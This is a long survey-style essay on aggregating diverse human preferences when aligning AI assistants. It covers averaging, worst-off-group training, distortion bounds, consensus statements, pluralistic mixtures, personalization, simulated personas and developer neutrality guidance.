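Anyone who wants a better average has to decide what to average. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize it, his theorem assumes that society's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, as individuals' do, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

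The main step is short. Because of the indifference condition, society's utility can depend only on the individual utilities, so it is some function $f(u_1,\dots,u_n)$. Now toss a coin between two prospects, one giving people the utilities $u$ and the other $v$. Everyone's expected utility is halfway between the two, and so is society's:

$$f\left(\tfrac12u+\tfrac12v\right)=\tfrac12f(u)+\tfrac12f(v)$$

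When this holds for all the available prospects, $f$ is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so giving everyone equal weight needs a separate argument, as does putting different people's utilities on a common scale. Some people also reject the idea that society should follow the expected utility axioms. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them, but both procedures score the same on an equally weighted sum.

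Adding up utilities also ignores how they are distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, so the sums are equal. Multiplying the utilities instead, a rule known as Nash welfare, favours the answer that everybody likes moderately.

### Why Shirali and colleagues choose the average

Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the limits of the data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, choices depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 5 to all of a group's rewards changes none of its choices. A good rule for combining rewards should therefore give the same ranking before and after such a shift. Here is an invented case:

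| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Answer B | 1 | 2 | 7 |

A has the higher sum both before the shift (4 against 3) and after it (9 against 8). Ranking the options by the worse-off group's reward puts B first before the shift (1 against 0) and A first after it (4 against 1). Ranking by Nash welfare also switches from B to A. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant always gives the same ranking for all rewards that fit the choices. They recommend equal weights, though they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

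The worst-off group may still deserve special protection. A developer could fix the starting point of each group's scale, for example by measuring how much each group gains over the untrained model's answers. But someone would have to justify that baseline, because raters' choices don't supply one.

Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can rank answers even by their average reward from comparison data without information about who made each choice. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 51.4% of comparisons, although B's average reward is 0.8 points higher. If everyone instead preferred A by 0.055 points, A would still win 51.4% of comparisons, but it would have the higher average reward.

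Knowing that the same person made two of the choices is enough for a partial correction. A full solution is possible if one rater of every type judges each pair. If type $u$ prefers A to B by $\Delta_u$, and the raters choose independently, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}$$

so the cases in which everyone agrees reveal the sum of the gaps. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The reward model's ranking agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

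The method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any similar method that trains the assistant directly must also discard them to find the right average. Committed supporters and opponents of assisted dying would almost never agree, so very little data on that question would be left. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which takes more resources but uses all the comparisons.

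### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for the group that the assistant serves worst. With $r_u$ as the reward model for group $u$, their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best explains that rater's choices, refits the models and repeats. It then trains the assistant in steps, each time raising the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

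In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews but ignored length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The main experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When both groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained assistants for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the assistants' answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained assistant won by each group's standards. The group that became the minority is listed second in each pair.

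| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the minorities than training on data in which the majorities outnumbered them ten to one, and it didn't appear to do worse for the majorities. Its advantage over training on equal groups was smaller, and the test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

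The GPT-2 test also didn't cover preferences that can't both be satisfied. A film review can be both positive and short, but an assistant can't both support and oppose the same assisted dying law. In the example with three groups, a rule that protects the worst-off group chooses the compromise whenever $c$ is above 0, even if people value it at only 1. The rule can therefore favour compromises that almost nobody likes. It also gives a group of ten people as much protection as a group of ten million.

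### How much can pooled comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage from seeing only comparisons. They give each answer a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and define distortion as the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained assistant}}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean that training always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 3 would mean that it can deliver as little as a third of the achievable average utility. The bounds depend on how decisively people choose, which is set by $\eta$, the number that multiplies the utility gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. With $\eta$ at 5, someone who assigns a utility of 1 to one answer and 0 to the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

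In an invented case with $\eta$ at 5, ten percent of raters give B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0. The other 90% barely care, giving A 0.045 and B 0. A wins 50.1% of comparisons, so training favours it, but its average utility is about 0.04 and B's is 0.1. If the assistant always gave A, people would get about 40% of the utility they would get from B.

Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each rater makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

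$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\eta$ is 5. The table gives their results for large $\eta$, with and without a limit on how far training may move the assistant from the starting model.

| Method | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
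| Standard reward training or DPO | at least about $\eta$, at most a multiple of $\eta^2$ | grows at least exponentially with $\eta$ |

With a limit, the distortion of standard training can be infinite for a given $\eta$, depending on how the developer picks the pairs to compare. Nash learning, which is closely related to a voting method called maximal lotteries, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the limit.

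These worst cases show that a developer can't defend a pooled stance as the best for people on average merely because it fits the comparisons well. They are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show how much deployed assistants lose. They also assume that average utility is the right goal and that one can compare different people's utilities.

### Statements written for acceptance

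In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind tested compromises more directly by asking people whether they agreed with them. They divided 3,211 people in the UK into 746 small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements for the group, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, based on that member's own opinion. The system picked the draft with the highest average prediction, and the members rated it on a seven-point scale.

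In one group of opinions about speed limits, one person wanted lower limits because of pollution and road deaths, another was mostly content, and a third wanted only some low limits reduced and better enforced. The system's statement was that current limits are appropriate but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution. None of the three had written that. The statement included some of the first person's reasons for lower limits, but not the lower limits themselves.

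Group members were on different sides in about half the rounds. In 40.8% of those rounds, a statement from the system won at least mild agreement from everyone. Across all rounds in a separate test, people preferred their favourite AI statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time.

Bakker and colleagues also tried choosing statements by the predicted agreement of the least satisfied member, and by the product of everyone's predicted agreement. They found no reliable differences between the methods in average or minimum agreement. Statements chosen for their average appeal already pleased the strongest dissenters more than other models' statements did. The method of combining people's predicted agreement may therefore matter less when a model can write something new than when it must pick from fixed options.

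The system's successor is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It predicts how each member would rank the drafts instead of how strongly they would agree. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that comparing strength of preference between people is questionable and may reward exaggeration. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes two rounds of voting. The system holds a simulated election among 16 drafts, repeats this until it has four winners, and lets the real members rank those four. The voting rule prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

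Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. The mediators had training and the promise of a bonus but were not professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In the main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side on the policy rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and it rose similarly in two other sets. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

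In 66.6% of rounds, participants ended by saying that the group statement, which none of them had written, expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They reported moving closer to the group in only 30.1% of rounds, so in at least a third of rounds people chose the group statement without reporting such a move. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if the statement doesn't fully match their view.

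Critics doubt that agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never argued for structuring discussion to end in consensus. A system trained to produce agreement might also learn to write statements too vague to reject.

### Do minorities get a fair share?

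Tessler and colleagues used numerical representations of the texts to estimate how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statements. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 0.36. But members' own positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

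Summaries of much larger groups look less fair. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarize 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and 1,000 others' opinions on how AI had changed their lives. The summaries were less representative of people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' than of the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers divided people at random into groups of similar relative size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

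A trained judge model supplied those scores, and its ratings of individual summaries correlated with people's at only about 0.48. Some self-described minorities also wrote hesitant answers that were hard to represent. The models wrote summaries without a simulated election or a chance for dissenters to object, so the study doesn't show that the Habermas Machine would fail with 1,000 people. But it suggests that a fair result in groups of five may not hold at a larger scale.

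### Acceptance and ordinary training

Participants in the DeepMind experiments said whether they agreed with a statement. Their answers are close to evidence of whether anyone accepts it, which is what the acceptance sense of "held by no one" concerns. Ordinary reward training records only which answer a rater prefers, not whether the rater agrees with it. The success of consensus statements therefore does not justify the compromises that reward training happens to produce.

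People outside a group may also reject a compromise that the group accepts. Bakker and colleagues sometimes generated a group's statements without the opinions of one or two members, who weren't told. Those members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, although they rated the quality about the same. Nearly all of an assistant's users are in a similar position, because they never took part in the ratings. To defend a compromise on assisted dying, a developer would have to ask people outside the rater pool whether they could accept it.

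## Would a mixture of real viewpoints do better than an average?

An assistant usually talks to one person at a time, so it doesn't need a single stance that everybody can accept. It could keep several viewpoints separate and use different ones in different conversations. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways for an assistant to reflect disagreement among people. Under Overton pluralism, it sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a particular viewpoint on request. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a given population would.

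An Overton answer doesn't choose between views, and the next section discusses whether that is better. Steerable and distributional assistants do choose, but they draw on a mixture of viewpoints to do it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the distributional goal as

$$P_M(y\mid x,g)\approx P_H(y\mid x,g)$$

where $P_M$ is the assistant's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_H$ is the share of people in population $g$ who would give it. In the visa example, such an assistant would put skilled workers first in a third of conversations, refugees in another third and relatives in the rest. It would never propose the even split, which standard training can favour almost every time.

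Somebody has to choose which population the mixture should represent, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which would be right for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Its raters, its users and the citizens of any one country may hold different mixes of views.

Ordinary alignment training seems to make the spread of a model's answers less like the spread of people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared the two on an international opinion survey, using a distance that is 0 when the spreads are identical. Llama 2 13B was 0.37 from US respondents before alignment training and 0.53 afterwards. By the same measure, US and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart.

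### Predicting a range of scores

One way to stop a reward model from hiding disagreement is to have it predict a range of scores for each answer. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, the reward model gives each answer an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

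where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Training chooses the averages and the spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. A divisive answer tends to get a wide spread, because it sometimes loses to answers that most people dislike and sometimes beats answers that most people like.

To measure how much disagreement a whole dataset contains, the researchers calculate

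$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The value was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method had detected the conflict without any information about which standard each rater was using.

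That is easier than detecting a difference in values, because careless raters would also widen the spread. The opening section's two imaginary groups, one nearly indifferent about assisted dying and the other bitterly split, would still look the same.

The method also doesn't produce viewpoints that an assistant could adopt. It models the scores of different answers as independent, so it could show that assisted dying and immigration both divide raters, but not whether raters who agree on one tend to agree on the other.

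Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest avoiding risky answers by rewarding the low end of an answer's range of scores instead of its average. In a test with prompts designed to get round safety training, one version of this cut how often the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one from 32% to 13%. On a contested question, the same approach would favour answers that few people strongly dislike, so it would again produce compromises.

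### Reward models in proportion to raters

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep viewpoints apart by training several reward models and giving each one a weight. If $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model $r_j$, the set's predicted support for A over B is the total weight of the models that score A higher:

$$\hat p(A\succ B)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A)>r_j(B)\big]$$

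The set is well calibrated if the combined weight of the models that prefer A is close to the real share of raters who prefer A, on average over all pairs. A model with weight 0.6 that prefers A and another with weight 0.4 that prefers B would exactly match the sixty–forty split on assisted dying.

The researchers build the set one model at a time. They train the first to fit the raters' shares, train each later one on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had lower error than any single model that puts all its weight on one answer in each pair. The gains tapered off at around six models.

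This comparison somewhat overstates the sets' advantage, because a single ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts a percentage and could match a sixty–forty split. Their advantage is clearer when majorities form a cycle. Three reward models, one for each visa group, reproduce all three two-to-one majorities, while a model with a single score per answer predicts three ties.

But a set can match the raters' shares perfectly and still contain only viewpoints that nobody holds. The three voters from an earlier section chose DDR, DRD and RDD, so two thirds of them want a Democrat for each office. A reward model that ranks DDD first, with a weight of two thirds, and one that ranks RRR first, with a weight of one third, match those shares exactly.

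The same thing can happen with a single question. Suppose half the raters rank three answers a > b > c and the other half rank them c > b > a. The raters split fifty–fifty on every pair, and none of them ranks b first. Six equally weighted reward models, one for each possible ranking, would also split fifty–fifty on every pair, but two of them would rank b first.

No one can recover the true mixture of raters from pooled comparisons, so Halpern and colleagues aim for any set that fits them. They leave out raters' identities partly because demographic groups explain only some of the disagreement and people's preferences shift with context. Those are good reasons not to sort raters into fixed groups, but a developer who recorded each rater's choices could see at once that no voter had chosen DDD or RRR.

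### Lotteries when majorities cycle

A lottery in this setting is a list of answers with a probability for each. To compare two lotteries, one draws an answer from each and asks a random rater which is better. A maximal lottery is one that wins at least half of these comparisons against every other lottery.

Nash learning from human feedback trains an assistant towards such a lottery. Munos and colleagues first train a model that reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who prefer each. They then look for the assistant that does best against its strongest possible rival:

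$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from assistant $\pi$ to one from assistant $\pi'$. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the solution is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people, whose majority preferences among three answers form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash solution gives one answer 30% of the time and each of the others 35%. Reward training without a penalty would always give the same answer, and a small change in the sizes of the types could switch it to another.

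The probabilities don't generally match the groups' sizes, though. Suppose the three visa groups are unequal and the even split isn't available:

| Group | Ranking | Share of raters | Probability of its favourite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-worker | a > b > c | 45% | 60% |
| Refugee | b > c > a | 35% | 10% |
| Family | c > a > b | 20% | 30% |

The refugee group is larger than the family group, but the maximal lottery gives the refugee group's favourite answer only a third as often as the family group's. This is because the probabilities depend on how large each majority is, and the answer that puts refugees first loses to the one that puts skilled workers first by 65 to 35.

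A maximal lottery also gives a probability of 100% to any answer that beats each of the others in a majority vote, so in that case it is no longer a mixture. The assistant would therefore always support assisted dying if 60% of raters did. It would always propose the even split of visas if that were available, although nobody ranks it first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this an advantage. In their example, three of five people like blue best, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first and blue last. Red wins under Borda, while the maximal lottery always picks blue, the majority's favourite. This is a good argument for the lottery if the assistant should follow the majority, but the lottery gives the two people who prefer red no chance of getting it.

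When each question has two answers, Nash learning amounts to a majority vote on each question. For the three voters, it would produce DDD. It offers the best worst-case guarantee on average utility, as the previous section described, but the resulting profile may be one that no one holds.

### One rater for everything, or a new one each time

A random dictatorship draws one rater and answers every question as that rater would. If rater $n$ has profile $s_n$ and a chance $\lambda_n$ of selection, the probability that the assistant ends up with profile $s$ is

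$$P_{\text{whole}}(s)=\sum_n\lambda_n\,\mathbf{1}[s_n=s]$$

Every profile that this method can produce belongs to at least one rater. If the assistant instead draws a new rater for each question $q$, the probabilities multiply:

$$P_{\text{fresh}}(s)=\prod_q\sum_n\lambda_n\,\mathbf{1}[s_{n,q}=s_q]$$

The table shows the difference for DDR, DRD and RDD when each voter has an equal chance of selection.

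| Resulting profile | One voter for all offices | New voter for each office |
|---|---|---|
| DDR, DRD or RDD | 100% | 44% |
| DDD | 0% | 30% |
| One Democrat and two Republicans | 0% | 22% |
| RRR | 0% | 4% |

If the assistant draws a new voter for each office, the most likely profile is DDD, at 30%, compared with 15% for each profile that a voter holds. It can also choose three Republicans, although every voter wanted two Democrats.

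As noted earlier, the two methods have the same expected effect on welfare, so keeping a rater's views together does not reduce expected welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that both methods remove the incentive to misreport that raters have under Borda, because a rater's answers matter only when the draw picks that rater.

The lottery can do very badly for people on average if a few of them care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this loss has no limit in the worst case. In four sets of real choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, they found only a limited loss, because preferences didn't follow that pattern.

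Training a separate model for every rater would be expensive, so they also worked out when a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect on everyone. But such a model randomizes each answer separately, so its profiles would look like those in the right-hand column of the table. The sets of reward models that Halpern and colleagues propose have the same problem if the assistant draws a new model from the set for each request.

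A developer would also have to decide how long each draw lasts. If it lasts for one conversation, someone who asks about assisted dying on Monday and immigration on Tuesday may get the views of two different raters. If it lasts as long as the user has an account, the answers are consistent, but the user always gets the views of one randomly chosen rater.

### When different users get different answers

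Suppose two sisters separately ask an assistant whether their dying father should be able to get a doctor's help to end his life. It tells one yes and the other no, only because it happened to draw on different raters' views. Each answer is a view that real people hold, but the mixture exists only across conversations, so neither sister learns that the assistant could have given the other answer.

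Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend distributional pluralism for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before giving it to people. They say random variation is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour. Halpern and colleagues consider distributional pluralism especially useful for creative work, and think a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested questions. Giving different people different plots for a short story is easier to defend than giving the sisters different advice.

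A faithful mixture also includes extreme views. If 1% of people hold a view that the rest find abhorrent, an assistant that answers a million questions on the subject will express it about 10,000 times. Sorensen and colleagues suggest allowing only reasonable answers, but someone has to decide what is reasonable. A strict limit could remove unpopular minority views along with dangerous ones.

Halpern and colleagues proved that a developer can remove outlying reward models from a set without losing too much calibration. They define an outlier as a model that disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best possible reward model. Removing outliers offers no protection when raters are closely divided. If raters split 60–40 on every pair, the best possible model disagrees with them 40% of the time and the worst 60%, so no model can disagree often enough to be an outlier.

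### Matching the assistant to the user

Personalization gives users answers that fit their own preferences, so they no longer depend on a random draw. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as a form of steerable pluralism. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, $\phi(A)$ is a list of answer A's features and $\theta_n$ is a list of how much person $n$ values each feature. The chance that this person prefers A to B is

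$$P_n(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_n\cdot(\phi(A)-\phi(B))}}$$

Standard reward training with weighted sums uses the same weights $\theta$ for everybody. Using separate weights $\theta_n$ for each user makes it possible to represent one user who values permissive answers on assisted dying and another who dislikes them. Few users supply enough choices to train a whole model, so, according to the social choice survey by Halpern and colleagues, developers describe each person by a few numbers, such as weights on shared reward models, and estimate these from a handful of choices.

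A mixture of real viewpoints could represent Dana, who wants a legal maximum income and almost no immigration, much better than a group label would. An assistant that knew only that she was an independent might give her centrist answers. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can produce stereotypes. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a model can change its answer on request without faithfully representing the viewpoint it was asked for.

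In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a personalization benchmark. Those gains cover a range of tasks, so they don't show that a personalized assistant would describe someone's view of assisted dying correctly.

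Personalization makes sense when users need different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so pooled training makes the assistant mention the grants less. A personalized assistant could still mention them to the students who need them. Many of Gârbacea's examples are similar, such as matching technical detail to a reader's expertise. Different tastes in length and formatting also caused much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data.

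An assistant that personalizes its stance on a contested question such as assisted dying would tell both supporters and opponents that they are right. Its view would then be one that someone holds, but only because it had copied the user's. A user who wanted to test their opinion would instead get better arguments for it. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalization may reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

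Gârbacea accepts this risk and proposes bounded personalization, in which the assistant adapts to each user within safety limits that are the same for everyone. But limits on dangerous content wouldn't stop an assistant from agreeing with each user about abortion. It might be more useful to let the assistant adapt its style and technical level but not its stances. Many users might not mind, since participants in the PRISM study thought it much more important for an assistant to be factual than to share their values.

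### Simulated viewpoints

Human raters judge only a tiny fraction of the questions that users ask, so building a mixture of viewpoints requires estimating how people would judge the rest. An easy way to do this is to have a language model answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 45-year-old Republican, or estimate how answers would vary across a whole population.

Models are bad at producing a spread of answers when given the same prompt repeatedly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. Five other families of models also chose certain numbers disproportionately often.

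GPT-4o predicted the spread of people's opinions much more accurately when asked for it directly than when it simulated individuals. Jang and colleagues had it answer 100 questions from Pew surveys as 100 simulated people, then compared the combined answers with those of real respondents. The error was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked the model what share of people would choose each option, the error was 0.22.

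A developer could therefore ask for the shares and use a random number generator to pick an answer. But shares for separate questions don't show which answers go together, so picking each answer separately could produce a combination of views that no one holds.

Developers can also train an AI judge to predict how raters will divide. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show the judge two answers and reward it with $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is its estimate of the share of people who prefer B, and $y$ is 1 if a single rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If the true share is $q$, the expected reward is

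$$1-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

which is highest when $p=q$. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true share, even though it learns from one choice per pair. This training reduced the average squared error of a Gemma model to 0.076, from 0.107 with the best prompting method. But the "raters" were another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen people. The judge learned to predict how an imaginary population divides, which helps only if that population resembles a real one.

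Recent evidence suggests that opinions in such populations follow party lines too closely. Bang, Kim and Min, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to US surveys. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were much too closely correlated, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three, with a standard deviation of opinion within each party that was only 41% of the human figure. A mixture of these personas would contain plenty of loyal Democrats and Republicans but few people like Dana.

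Common remedies, such as telling the model that real people hold mixed views or giving each persona a life story, mostly made the answers more random. With the Qwen model, they made a persona's answers only 33% to 59% as consistent as those of real people who were asked again ten days later. This inconsistency was part of the reason the correlations looked more human.

The researchers got better results by giving each persona lasting traits, including its interest in politics, its priorities among six values and the issues on which it departs from its party. On one survey, this reduced the error in the correlations to 1.68. Other methods had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 after the researchers adjusted them to answer about as consistently as people do. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. But the method assigns the traits at random and uses no individual's survey answers, so a simulated public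 could have realistic correlations and still include combinations of views that no real person holds.

Starting from real people's answers seems more promising. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave three open models individuals' actual responses to some survey questions and had them predict how the same people would answer others. The correlations between given and predicted answers matched those between the people's own answers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.73 between the two sets of correlations. The models were better at predicting whether two opinions go together than how strongly. Newer models weren't reliably better, since the latest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three measures. A developer who wanted to mix real raters' viewpoints would therefore need to test each new model on those raters' answers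 that it had not seen.

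## Should the assistant decline to take a side?

An assistant that follows an average or draws on a mixture of viewpoints still gives the user a stance. It could abstain instead, but there are several ways to abstain, and some help the user much more than others. The table shows four possible responses to the question "Should terminally ill adults be able to get a doctor's help to die?"

| Practice | Possible response |
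|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't help with questions about this topic." |
| Withholding an opinion | "I won't give a view of my own, but I can explain the law or the arguments." |
| Describing the main positions | "Supporters think adults should control how they die. Opponents fear that frail people would feel pressured. Some people would allow it only in the last weeks of life." |
| Helping users apply their own values | "Would you accept a small risk that someone is pressured if the law spared many others a painful death? Would any safeguard change your mind?" |

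Only the first response gives the user no help with the question, and an assistant can easily combine the other three. None of them says whether assisted dying should be legal, but they aren't equally neutral. Someone who thinks that ending a life is always wrong might object that the last response already treats the question as a matter of weighing risks.

### What developers and the US government ask for

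Developers' published guidance discourages blanket refusal. According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an earlier Model Spec described refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample question about whether the model prefers the current or the former US president. In the approved answer, the model says that it has no personal political beliefs and tries not to pick sides, but is happy to discuss both presidents' policies. OpenAI rejects an answer that picks the current president and another that promises to like whichever one the user likes.

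OpenAI has revised the document since then, including in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Taking a side on request could mean arguing a position for the user or giving the assistant's own opinion. If a user preparing for a debate wants the best case for assisted dying, the assistant can write it without asserting anything on its own behalf. If a user asks for the assistant's opinion and it says it favours legalization, it has asserted a stance, and where that stance came from matters again.

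The new version also makes human agency one of its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that lets the model help users reflect but tells it not to treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This guidance resembles the fourth practice in the table. Mowshowitz finds the new document similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases.

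Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly, by default, offer balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. If a user asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. This seems more candid than OpenAI's sample answer from 2025. Whether or not models have beliefs as people do, nearly all those that Aldahoul and colleagues tested gave largely the same policy answers when the options were shuffled. A user who is told that an assistant has no political beliefs may wrongly conclude that it has no political lean.

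An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that the US government buys to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes the order as barring "woke" AI from federal contracts. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them, so a stance that the developer discloses may comply. The order's own example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and many Americans would say that this choice already takes a side.

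### How companies measure neutrality

OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically charged. In one charged prompt, the user asks why "we" are funding racist border militarization while children die seeking asylum. OpenAI wants an answer that covers different viewpoints without endorsing the user's framing. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that the test penalizes a model for acting as if it has political opinions, amplifying the user's emotional language or covering a contested topic one-sidedly. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining what it means by bias.

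By this test, GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. But most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

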